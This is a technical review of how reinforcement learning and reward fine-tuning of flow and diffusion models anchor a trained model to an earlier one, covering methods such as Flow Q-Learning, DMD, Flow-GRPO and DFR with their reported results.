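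### Flow Q-Learning, step by step

Park and colleagues work on offline reinforcement learning, which trains a control policy from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, without collecting new data. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. The record can't correct the critic's mistakes about actions it doesn't contain, so a policy that maximises Q will drift towards actions the critic overrates. The policy therefore has to stay near the recorded behaviour.

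That behaviour often includes several distinct ways of doing the same thing, which a flow policy can represent and a single normal distribution cannot. But training a flow policy to raise Q means passing gradients back through every step of its sampler, which is slow and often unstable. Flow Q-Learning (FQL) avoids this by training a separate student, which turns a state and a sample of noise into an action in one network evaluation. Each round of training has three updates:

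1. The student chooses an action *a′* for the next state *s′*, and the critic's estimate Q(s, a) moves towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate γQ(s′, a′).
2. The flow policy learns to imitate the record. The algorithm mixes a recorded action *a* with noise *z* in a random proportion *t*, giving (1 − t)z + ta, and trains the flow network to predict the velocity *a* − *z* at that point.
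3. The algorithm draws new noise, runs the flow policy from it for ten steps, and runs the student once from the same noise. It then adjusts the student to lower the loss below.

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\Big[-Q\big(s,\mu(s,z)\big)+\alpha\,\big\|\mu(s,z)-\mu_{\text{flow}}(s,z)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here μ is the student's output and μ_flow is the output of the flow policy's ten steps. The value term improves the action, and the distillation term anchors the student to the flow policy's output from the same noise. Only the student is deployed. The flow policy serves as the earlier model, but it isn't frozen. It keeps learning from the recorded data while the student trains, and it never trains on reward.

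Park and colleagues tested FQL on 73 simulated tasks from two benchmark suites, OGBench and D4RL. They also built a variant, FBRAC, that uses the same networks but trains the flow policy itself, with value gradients running back through its steps and the imitation loss as the restraint. The table gives success rates in per cent on some of the OGBench tasks:

| Tasks | FQL | FBRAC | Best other method |
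|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 60 | 16 | 33 |
| Arm moving two cubes | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| Smaller button puzzle | 30 | 14 | 21 |
| Larger button puzzle | 17 | 13 | 29 |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 9 | 4 | 26 |
| Average of all 50 tasks without camera input | 44 | 29 | 31 |

The 31 in the last row is for ReBRAC, whose policy is a normal distribution. FQL also led on D4RL's maze tasks, 84 to 79, but trailed ReBRAC on the benchmark's robot-hand tasks, 52 to 59.

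The large gap between FQL and FBRAC reflects both FQL's different restraint and its avoidance of the long chain of gradients. Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the latter. They did not train the same one-step student with a KL penalty in place of the distance, which would have isolated the effect of the restraint.

The weight α is the most important setting and needs tuning for each environment. Park and colleagues searched from 3 to 1,000 on most tasks and up to 30,000 on the robot-hand tasks. For policies that continued training in the simulator after offline training, they chose 3 for D4RL's large mazes, 30 for the ball task, 300 for the two cubes and 1,000 for the larger button puzzle. Some of this spread comes from differences in reward scale, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies Q by ten and requires ten times the α to get the same policy. The rest reflects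 the quality of the data, because there is less reason to stay close to the recorded behaviour when it is poor. For new tasks, Park and colleagues recommend rescaling Q first and then trying values from 0.03 to 10.

FQL also has to run the flow policy's ten steps for every training batch. Nguyen and Yoo (2025), in *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, object that distillation makes the finished policy fast by moving computation into training. Their policy learns the average velocity over a whole stretch of the path, so it can jump from noise to action in one step without a teacher. It is trained to imitate the recorded actions, with no same-noise pairs, and it outscored every method they compared it with on D4RL, so a good one-step policy doesn't require matching a teacher's output from the same noise.

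### A cheaper anchor with a looser bound

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, keep the imitating flow policy but evaluate its network only once per comparison. Their method, FAN, draws a straight line from the noise ε to the student's action π(s, ε) and picks a random point on it, a_t = (1 − t)ε + tπ(s, ε). It then compares the direction of the line with the flow policy's velocity *v* at that point:

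$$\mathcal{L}_B=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\big(\pi(s,\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\big)-v(s,t,a_t)\big\|^2$$

This resembles the velocity anchor used for image models, except that the student has no velocity of its own and its whole jump stands in for one. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_s\,W_2^2\;\le\;e^{2L}\,\mathcal{L}_B$$

where L limits how quickly the flow policy's velocity can change from one point to another. One way to see this is to follow the straight line and the flow policy's own path from the same noise. The gap between them starts at zero. It grows because the line's direction is wrong by the amount that the loss measures, and because the velocity differs between the two paths by at most L times the current gap. Errors compound by a factor of at most e^L over the whole path, and squaring gives e^{2L}. The loss therefore bounds the same-noise distance, which in turn bounds the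 Wasserstein distance.

The factor can make the bound very weak. It is 7.4 for L = 1, about 400 for L = 3 and about 22,000 for L = 5. Lee and colleagues note that standard networks always have a finite L, but L can still be large. The anchor also isn't zero for a student that reproduces the flow policy's actions exactly, because flow paths usually curve and the student's straight line would disagree with the velocities along it. Nguyen and Yoo explain that the paths curve because the velocity at a noisy point is an average over all the recorded actions that might lie ahead.

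With this anchor, FAN solved the smaller button puzzle in every run, against 30% for FQL, and raised the success rate from 17% to 42% on the larger puzzle and from 29% to 46% on the two cubes. Both scored 60% on the ball task, and FAN scored slightly lower on D4RL's mazes. Much of the improvement may come from FAN's critic, which also differs from FQL's. When Lee and colleagues kept the new critic and tried other anchors, FAN's was the best or within 5% of the best on four of five tasks. That test somewhat favours FAN, because they applied its anchor to both the policy and the critic, but applied the FQL-style anchor only to the policy.

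### When the anchor holds a policy back

FAN's policies can also keep training in the simulator after offline training. For that phase, Lee and colleagues lowered the anchor's weights to allow more exploration, and success on the larger button puzzle rose from 17% to 100%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the weight more directly in *ReinFlow*. ReinFlow takes a flow policy trained on demonstrations and improves it by trial and error, adding learned noise to the sampler's steps so that the policy tries new actions. One optional penalty is half the squared distance between the actions that the new and old policies produce from the same starting noise, with the added noise switched off.

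On a simulated humanoid, a strong distance penalty kept the policy's performance near that of the imitation-trained policy it started from. As Zhang and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight, the policy earned more reward, approaching the performance of a version trained with a bonus for varied actions instead of the penalty. They concluded that the distance penalty is generally unnecessary, and they suspect that FQL's distillation term partly explains why FQL improved less than ReinFlow in online training.

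It is not entirely clear which policy served as the anchor. The text describes the anchor as the pretrained policy, but the pseudocode uses the policy from the previous iteration, which would make the penalty a kind of trust region. A policy stuck at its starting level is more consistent with a fixed anchor, since an anchor that moves would mostly slow the policy's progress.

The result comes from one environment, but it is consistent with the reasons for anchoring. ReinFlow's reward comes from the simulator and is what Zhang and colleagues want to maximise, and its demonstrations are mediocre, so anchoring has little to protect. In FQL the reward signal is a critic whose estimates can't be checked outside the recorded data, so anchoring guards against real errors.

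### Same-noise pairs in image distillation

An action has at most a few dozen numbers, so running the earlier model for each comparison takes little compute. An image has far more, and a diffusion model may need hundreds of network evaluations to produce one. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) aims to avoid that computation by training a student to generate an image in a single step. The method, DMD, uses no reward. The student starts as a copy of the teacher's weights, and all of its training is meant to preserve what the teacher does.

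The main objective is the reverse KL from the student's images to the teacher's. An image's probability cannot be computed directly, but training needs only the gradient of this objective, which depends on each distribution's score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The frozen teacher provides its own score, and a second diffusion model, trained continually on the student's latest images, provides the student's. The difference between the two scores moves each generated image towards images that are likely under the teacher and away from those the student produces too often.

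In a toy problem with two clusters of data, this objective filled the nearer cluster and missed the other, which is the weakness of reverse KL described in the previous section. DMD therefore adds a same-noise loss. Before training, the teacher generates images from known noise with a deterministic sampler, and these are stored. During training, the student receives the same noise, and the loss measures how different its image looks from the stored one using LPIPS, which compares features from an image-recognition network instead of pixels. With this loss added, the student covered both clusters.

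The larger experiments used FID, which reflects both quality and variety by comparing the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, the full method scored 2.66. Removing the same-noise loss raised this to 5.58, and many of the pictures showed the same grey car. Removing the KL objective instead gave 3.82. The order reversed on the more varied ImageNet pictures, where KL alone scored 5.61 and the same-noise loss alone scored 9.21. The pictures made with the same-noise loss alone lacked realistic structure. It seems that a wider range of images makes it harder for a one-step network to copy the teacher's exact mapping from noise to image, so the network depends more on an objective that doesn't require this.

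The same seven researchers dropped the loss in the next version of their method, DMD2. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. One is the computing time needed to produce the pairs. The large image generator SDXL takes about five seconds per pair, so covering the 12 million prompts used for the original DMD would take about 700 days on an A100 graphics processor, more than four times the computing time for all of DMD2's training. The other reason is that the loss ties the student to the teacher's sampling paths, which limits the student's quality to the teacher's.

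Simply deleting the loss made training unstable, with the average brightness of the pictures rising and falling periodically. Yin and colleagues traced this to the second diffusion model, which could not keep up with the changing student. Updating it five times for each update of the student solved the problem. They then added an adversarial (GAN) loss, in which a classifier learns to tell generated pictures from real ones and the student learns to fool it. The two sets of ImageNet results are:

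| Training objective | FID in the DMD experiments | FID in the DMD2 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| KL and same-noise loss | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Same-noise loss only | 9.21 | not tested |
| KL only | 5.61 | 3.48 |
| KL only, five updates of the second model | not tested | 2.61 |
| As above, plus the adversarial loss | not tested | 1.51 |

The two papers report different FIDs after removing the same-noise loss, 5.61 in one and 3.48 in the other, and the difference remains unexplained. More frequent updates fully reversed the damage to FID. Judged by FID, the same-noise loss had mostly been compensating for an inaccurate estimate elsewhere in the training.

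DMD2 still used the loss briefly at the start of training its one-step version of SDXL, on 10,000 same-noise pairs, to remove blocky artefacts that the four-step version did not have.

### Whether an anchored student can surpass its teacher

An anchored student can't be better than its teacher when the anchor is the only objective, because any departure from the teacher's output, even an improvement, raises the loss. The best it can reach may even be below the teacher's best, because same-noise pairs require a deterministic sampler. The ImageNet teacher scored 2.32 with such a sampler and a better 1.36 with one that adds fresh noise during sampling.

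But DMD2's results do not show that removing the anchor lifted the student above its teacher. Without the anchor and with stable training, the student scored 2.61, still worse than the teacher's 2.32. It overtook the teacher only after the adversarial loss added real photographs to its training, scoring 1.51, and 1.28 with longer training. Yin and colleagues did not test the adversarial loss together with the same-noise loss, so the ablation does not show how much the anchor would have limited the student.

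In FQL, the student is trained with a value term as well as the anchor, because it is meant to act better than the policy it copies. The anchor limits how far each action can move toward higher value, and α sets that limit. If α is too high, the teacher's performance again limits the student's, much as it did for ReinFlow's humanoid. So a student can surpass its teacher if it has another source of information about what is better and the anchor is weak enough to let it use that information.

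### Restoring variety by correcting the first step

FID compares whole collections of images, so it can miss a loss of variety within a single prompt. Yin and colleagues checked for this by generating four images per prompt and averaging the LPIPS distance between them. The four-step DMD2 student scored 0.61 and its SDXL teacher 0.64, a difference they call a slight degradation.

Later measurements on other models showed larger losses of diversity. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated ten images per prompt and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the images' features from DINOv3, an image-recognition network. A four-step DMD student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.214, and its teacher scored 0.269.

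To find where diversity was lost, Tang and colleagues replaced the student's first step with the teacher's steps over the same stretch of denoising, then let the student finish the image in its usual three remaining steps. Diversity rose to 0.312 and increased for 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing later steps as well added little, since the first step alone accounted for 91% of the gain. The student's first step had been making the partly denoised images too similar, though its later steps could still turn different ones into different pictures.

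Their repair, ReSeed, applies a same-noise anchor to the first step only. Starting from the same prompt and noise, it compares the student's first-step velocity with the teacher's average velocity over the same interval, so the teacher never has to finish an image. Matching these velocities is equivalent to matching the images the two models have reached by the end of that interval. The student's original weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only a small set of constants added to the network's internal signals during the first step, and these number at most 0.004% of the student's parameter count. About 8,000 prompt-and-noise pairs are enough for the image models, compared with the millions that made the original DMD loss take so much compute.

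A short calculation shows why matching individual outputs should also preserve the differences between them. Let e(z) be the student's error on noise *z* at the end of the first step. The difference between the results for two independent draws, *z* and *z′*, is then wrong by e(z) − e(z′), and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e(z)-e(z')\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|e(z)\|^2-2\,\|\mathbb{E}\,e(z)\|^2\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|e(z)\|^2$$

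The right-hand side is twice the same-noise anchor. The subtracted term is the error common to all seeds, which shifts every image in the same way and doesn't reduce variety. Tang and colleagues prove this bound for the end of the first step, but it doesn't extend to the finished image, so they also checked the link empirically. Between the original student and the best of seven stages of ReSeed training, the average error in these differences fell by a factor of 2.7 while the diversity of the finished images rose from 0.213 to 0.290.

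They tested the repair on three image generators and a video generator:

| Model | Diversity of the student | With ReSeed | Diversity of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.214 | 0.294 | 0.269 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.283 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.158 | 0.234 | 0.242 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | 0.337 | 0.429 | 0.501 |

The video row uses an older version of the feature network, so its values are not comparable with the others. FID improved on all three image generators, for example from 40.2 to 34.7 on FLUX.1-dev.

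Other measures of quality fell. On both Stable Diffusion models, the images matched their prompts slightly less well, and two scores that predict human preference dropped by 0.7% to 2.8%. The video model's picture quality score fell from 0.698 to 0.675, and its videos contained much less motion. The repaired Stable Diffusion students are also more varied than their teachers, which a faithful copy would not be. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from images that don't follow the prompt. Yin and colleagues suspected the same of a competing SDXL student that scored higher than theirs on diversity and lower on matching the text.

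Tang and colleagues compared ReSeed with DP-DMD, which builds a similar first-step target into the distillation itself. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the two methods had similar diversity and FID. On the older model, DP-DMD reached a diversity of 0.282 but its FID worsened to 43.3, while ReSeed's improved to 33.5. Unlike DP-DMD, ReSeed works on a student that someone else has already distilled, and users can scale the added constants afterwards to trade diversity against fidelity to the prompt. All four models are flow-based transformers, and Tang and colleagues have not tested whether the first step matters as much in older diffusion designs.

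## Holding each denoising step of an image model to the original

Comparing finished images generated from the same noise requires running both models to the end. Reward training for image generators usually compares the models one denoising step at a time instead. Both models receive the same noisy image, and training penalises the difference between their denoising updates. Most papers call this a KL penalty, although nobody can directly compute the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images.

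### Why the penalty covers the whole path

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities. An image generator that adds noise at each step has no such formula for a finished picture, because many sequences of noisy images can end in the same one. If x_T is the starting noise and x₀ is the picture, then

$$p(x_0)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_{t-1}|x_t)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

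and the integral runs over every possible noisy image at every step. A deterministic sampler needs no such integral, but the probability of its picture depends on how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around each point on the way. Liu and colleagues cite the cost of estimating this as one reason why Flow-GRPO adds noise during training.

The probability of a whole path, from the starting noise through every intermediate image to the picture, is much easier to compute. It is the product inside the integral, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The KL divergence between the two models' paths is therefore a sum over steps:

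$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim\pi}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x_t)\big)$$

The starting noise adds nothing, because both models draw it from the same distribution. Grouping the paths by the picture they end in splits the same quantity another way:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x_0)\,\|\,\pi_0(x_0)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim\pi}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\text{path}|x_0)\,\|\,\pi_0(\text{path}|x_0)\big)$$

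The last term is never negative, so the path KL is an upper bound on the KL between finished images. For text, the token divergences add up to exactly the divergence between answers, because the answer consists of all the tokens generated.

The network sets only the mean of each step's normal distribution. A fixed noise schedule sets the variance, which is the same for both models. If the fine-tuned model's mean is m, the original's is m₀, and the variance is s², the KL divergence for the step is ‖m − m₀‖²/(2s²).

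The bound can be very loose, even with a single step. Suppose the starting noise *z* follows a standard normal distribution, and the earlier model outputs 0.8*z* plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. A new model outputs −0.8*z* plus the same amount of fresh noise. Both models' outputs follow the standard normal distribution, so the KL between their output distributions is zero. But for a given *z*, the centres differ by 1.6*z*, so the path KL, averaged over *z*, is 2.56/0.72, or about 3.6 nats.

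### How a KL penalty becomes a velocity anchor

In a flow model, the centre of each step depends on the network's velocity *v*. For Flow-GRPO's sampler, Liu and colleagues obtain

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=w_t\,\big\|v(x_t,t)-v_0(x_t,t)\big\|^2,\qquad w_t=\frac{\big(2t+(1-t)\,\sigma_t^2\big)^2\,\Delta t}{8\,t^2\,\sigma_t^2}$$

Here *t* runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture, Δt is the step length, and σ_t sets how much noise the sampler adds. Apart from the weight w_t, this is the velocity anchor, the squared difference between the two models' velocities at the same noisy image.

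In image models, there is therefore little difference between a global penalty and a per-output anchor. The formula comes from a divergence between distributions, but training penalises a squared difference at each noisy image. When an image paper reports that a KL penalty prevented reward hacking, this is evidence for step-by-step anchoring. "KL" and "velocity" penalties are two weightings of the same quantity. The penalty is still averaged over steps and prompts, so it sets no limit on any single step.

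### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. The first is for scene composition and uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of the objects in each picture. The second is for the legibility of text. The third, PickScore, comes from a network trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. They also used the model from each run to generate pictures for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the rewards. Three other networks scored these pictures: one for aesthetics, one (DeQA) for distortions and other low-level flaws, and one (ImageReward) for likely human preference.

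| Training run | Task score | Aesthetics | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.63 composition, 0.59 text, 21.72 PickScore | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Composition, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Composition, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
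| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On the first two rewards, the penalty prevented nearly all of the damage to picture quality and barely lowered the task score. On PickScore, quality did not fall even without the penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the overlap between PickScore and the quality measures. There the penalty kept the images from collapsing into a single style. Liu and colleagues showed this with example images but did not measure it.

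The learning curves show that the penalised runs eventually reached the same reward as the unpenalised runs with their quality intact. This suggests that the penalty does more than slow training down. If slower training were the only reason it protected quality, stopping early would work as well. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, did measure the effect on variety. They trained another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on PickScore and then generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. One of their measures, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different pictures a set contains. It fell from 5.1 to 2.8 without a penalty and to 3.6 with one, so the penalty prevented about a third of the loss. The penalty also reduced the reward gain by more than half. PickScore rose from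 0.226 to 0.233 with the penalty and to 0.243 without it (on a scale a hundred times smaller than the one in the table).

In the Flow-GRPO experiment, by contrast, the penalised run kept 94% of the gain in PickScore. The two experiments used different models and penalty weights. Training length may also matter. A penalised run needs more steps to catch up, so stopping both runs at the same step would overstate how much the penalty reduces the gain.

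### Dropping the noise weighting

The weight in the step-by-step KL formula is far from even. Flow-GRPO sets σ_t = a√(t/(1−t)), where *a* is a constant, and substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{a}{2}\right)^{2}\frac{1-t}{t}\;\big\|v-v_0\big\|^2$$

For steps of equal length, a given change in velocity adds 81 times as much to the penalty at t = 0.1, when the picture is almost finished, as at t = 0.9, when it is mostly noise. Training can therefore alter the model at early steps with the least penalty.

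Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, argue that reward training exploits this unevenness. They remove the weight and penalise ‖v − v₀‖² equally at every noise level. Their model, Bagel, writes out some reasoning about the prompt before generating a picture, and they train both parts together with GRPO. A network trained on people's preferences provides the reward by scoring how well the picture matches the prompt. The unweighted penalty applies only to the image part, while the text part keeps an ordinary KL penalty.

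They compared three versions of the image penalty:

- With no penalty, the reward on held-out prompts rose and then fell, and the pictures developed unnatural, oversaturated textures.
- With the weighted KL penalty, grid-like artefacts appeared by step 250, and they stopped the run. The training reward had dropped substantially, which they take as evidence that the penalty was already strong enough.
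- With the unweighted velocity penalty, training stayed stable and the pictures kept realistic textures.

The result fits their explanation, since a penalty can be strong overall and still barely penalize the noisiest steps. But the evidence is limited to training curves and sample pictures from one model, with no table of quality scores. A fairer test would vary the strength of both penalties and compare the pictures at equal reward. Liu and colleagues' full method also scored higher than Flow-GRPO on scene composition, 0.90 against 0.86 when both models wrote out reasoning first, but it trained the reasoning text as well, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

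### Reward-weighted training with a velocity anchor

Without the noise weight, the penalty is no longer a KL divergence, and the bound on the KL between finished images no longer follows directly. However, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* that the unweighted velocity difference, averaged over noise levels and over the new model's noisy images, bounds the squared Wasserstein distance between the two models' finished images, up to a factor of e^{2L}. The same factor appears in FAN's bound for control policies.

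Their method, ORW-CFM-W2, never needs the probability of a picture. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The current model generates a batch of pictures, and the reward function scores them.
2. The algorithm mixes each picture with fresh noise in a random proportion.
3. The network learns to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the picture, as in ordinary flow training, but each picture's loss carries a weight of exp(τr), where *r* is its reward and τ sets how strongly reward counts.
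4. The loss also includes α‖v − v₀‖² at the same noisy image.

Fan and colleagues first analysed the method without the anchor. If the network fits its weighted data perfectly, each round multiplies the probability of every picture by its weight and rescales the total to one. After *N* rounds,

$$\pi_N(x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(x)\,e^{N\tau r(x)}$$

This is the solution of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(Nτ). Training for longer therefore has the same effect as steadily weakening a KL penalty, and as *N* grows, all the probability moves to the single picture with the highest reward. With τ = 1, for instance, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two pictures by only 1.1 in one round but by about 22,000 after a hundred. A network never fits its data perfectly, so the formula gives the direction of the change but not its exact size.

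With the anchor, the update becomes

$$\pi_n(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{n-1}(x)\,e^{\tau r(x)-\kappa D_{n-1}(x)}$$

where D(x) is the average squared velocity difference on noisy versions of picture *x*, and κ is proportional to α. A picture gains probability only while its reward outweighs the change in the network's behaviour around it. If the distribution settles, τr − κD must be equal for all the pictures that the model still generates. The anchor thus acts as a separate charge on each picture, and the charge increases as the velocities around that picture move away from the original.

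Fan and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits to produce only even ones, using a classifier's probability of "even" minus its probability of "odd" as the reward. With no anchor, the generator produced almost the same image every time. Raising α from 0 to 0.8 made the final samples more varied with little loss of reward. On CIFAR-10, where the reward favoured pictures that compress well, raising α from 0 to 1 brought the model steadily closer to its starting point and lowered its final reward.

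The distance on that trade-off curve comes from the Wasserstein bound, and so from the velocity difference that the anchor penalises. A larger α should reduce that distance, so the curve shows that developers can control the trade-off but is weak evidence about variety. The sample pictures are more direct evidence. On the prompt "cat in sky", Stable Diffusion 3 gave nearly identical images after training without an anchor, whether with Fan and colleagues' method or with two others, RAFT and ReFT. Adding the anchor prevented this collapse in all three, so its benefit doesn't depend on one training rule.

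### When the steps change but the pictures do not

The example with 0.8z and −0.8z illustrates the main objection to the velocity anchor. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the anchor penalises changes in the sampling steps even when the distribution of finished pictures stays the same. Developers usually care about the pictures, so part of the penalty may prevent harmless changes and leave less room for changes that raise the reward.

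Their alternative, DFR, is a global penalty in the strict sense, because it depends only on the distribution of finished pictures. It starts from a measure R(π) of how far that distribution is from the desired one. Training needs a score for each picture, so DFR uses the rate at which R would fall if that picture became slightly more common. For a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), this gives

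$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\|x-x'\|^{b}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\|x-y\|^{b},\qquad 0<b<2$$

The first term rewards a picture for differing from the new model's other pictures, and the second penalises it for differing from the earlier model's pictures. Passaro and colleagues multiply the score by a coefficient and add the result to the normalised task reward.

Suppose the earlier model outputs +1 and −1 equally often, and the new model outputs +1 three times in four. With b = 1, an output of +1 is on average 0.5 from the new model's outputs and 1 from the earlier model's, so it scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. An output of −1 scores 1.5 − 1 = +0.5. The score thus favors the rarer output, and both scores return to zero once the new model outputs +1 and −1 equally often. They also stay at zero if the new model only swaps which noise leads to which output. However, like a reverse KL penalty,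 the score can only affect pictures that the new model still generates.

The current model generates a group of pictures for each prompt, and the algorithm estimates the first average within that group. It estimates the second using eight pictures from the earlier model. It measures distances in Stable Diffusion's compressed representation of the pictures, so the MMD version needs no additional network. Passaro and colleagues built two other versions. One matches the mean and covariance of features from image-recognition networks, as FID does. The other rewards only dissimilarity within the group, measured by DreamSim, a network trained to match people's sense of visual similarity.

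They added each version to RAM, an existing method that trains a model on its own pictures with weights based on reward and already includes a velocity anchor. Reward hacking worsens as training proceeds, so they compared the first checkpoint from each run to reach a given task score. For each prompt, they measured drift as the Fréchet distance (the quantity behind FID) from the earlier model's pictures, and diversity as the average DreamSim distance between the new model's own pictures. To be fair to the other versions, they computed diversity with a part of DreamSim that no version used in training. The table gives averages over three runs at a task score of 0.96:

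| Restraint | Drift, composition | Diversity, composition | Drift, text | Diversity, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, untrained on reward | 0 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.258 |
| Velocity anchor | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| Velocity anchor and MMD | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| Velocity anchor and feature matching | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| Velocity anchor and DreamSim | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

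The largest gain in diversity was 29%, from 0.174 to 0.225 on scene composition. The largest reduction in drift came from feature matching on text, which drifted 12% less than a run that used a velocity anchor of the same strength. The most diverse composition model recovered only about 40% of the variety lost with the velocity anchor alone.

Strengthening the velocity anchor could not match these results. On scene composition, a stronger anchor improved diversity at a score of 0.95, from 0.163 at a weight of 1 to 0.184 at a weight of 3. At a weight of 4, the model never reached 0.95, and only a weight of 2 reached 0.96 in every run. DFR reaches combinations of score and diversity that the velocity anchor alone does not. It adds 3% to 9% to the computing time per training step and takes more steps to reach a given score than an equally strong velocity anchor alone.

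Passaro and colleagues nevertheless keep the velocity anchor in every version, to stabilise training and limit drift. Their results therefore support adding a penalty on the finished pictures, and do not show that such a penalty can replace step-by-step anchoring. Both also pull the new model towards the biases of the earlier one. (Data-regularised diffusion training, which the section on replay covers, uses real or previously generated images for this purpose.)

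### Constant entropy, falling variety

Developers of language models often monitor variety through entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and some add a reward for keeping it high. Tan and colleagues show why the same approach fails for flow models. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance and its number of dimensions *d*, so each denoising step has an entropy of

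$$H_t=\frac{d}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t\big)$$

This formula does not depend on the network's weights. Training moves the centres of the steps but leaves their spread unchanged, so the entropy stays constant even as different starting noises increasingly lead to similar pictures. In the reported training runs, entropy stayed flat while the variance of the pictures' features fell.

Rewarding this entropy therefore did not make FLUX.1-dev's pictures more varied. The average distance between the pictures' features was 0.70 before training, and it fell to 0.53 with the reward and 0.54 without it. When Tan and colleagues instead rewarded the spread in PickScore's feature space, the distance rose to 0.69, while PickScore fell from 0.243 to 0.239.

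The velocity anchor compares the centres, so it doesn't have the same blind spot, but it can't distinguish a change that destroys variety from one that preserves it. Suppose the earlier model's step takes two noisy images to +1 and −1. Training could shift these results to 2 and 0, which keeps them two units apart, or shift both to 0, which makes them identical. Each result moves by one unit in both cases, so the anchor's penalty is the same.

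This may explain why penalties aimed directly at variety compare well with the velocity anchor. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a moderate version of their feature-based reward beat the KL-penalised run on PickScore (0.240 to 0.233) and feature distance (0.66 to 0.61). They tried several strengths of their reward but only one of the KL penalty, so the comparison is less careful than the one for DFR.

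### Whether the original is the right target at every step

All of these anchors treat the earlier model as an equally good guide at every sampling step. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give two reasons to doubt this. The first is that the early steps settle the broad content of a picture, such as its pose and background, while the late ones add fine detail. Variety of content therefore depends on the early steps, and anchoring the late ones lowers reward for little benefit. They call anchoring all steps alike "indiscriminate regularisation".

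The second reason, reference mismatch, is that the reward may be higher for images with features that the earlier model rarely produces. If people prefer a painting style with finer brushwork than the model's own, an anchor at the late steps hinders the change that training is meant to produce. Strengthening the anchor then preserves the old style as well as variety.

Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), leaves training alone and combines the two models when a user generates a picture. At each step, the sampler follows a weighted average of their predictions:

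$$\gamma(t)\,f_0(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f(x_t,t)$$

The weight γ falls from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last, so the earlier model determines the broad content and the fine-tuned model completes the image on its own. A user can change how quickly γ falls without retraining, but both networks must run for much of the denoising process.

A KL penalty lacks this flexibility. Jena and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 50, and each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs. With PickScore as the reward, the larger model, SDXL, produced good images at a weight of 10. The smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1, so a weight tuned for one model did not work for the other.

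AIG balanced reward and diversity better than the KL penalty on both models, but the comparison put the KL penalty at a disadvantage. To save memory and keep training stable, Jena and colleagues passed gradients, including the penalty's, back through only the last sampling step, where by their own account an anchor helps diversity least. In their user study, with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG for both diversity and quality, but they were comparing it with a model trained without a penalty.

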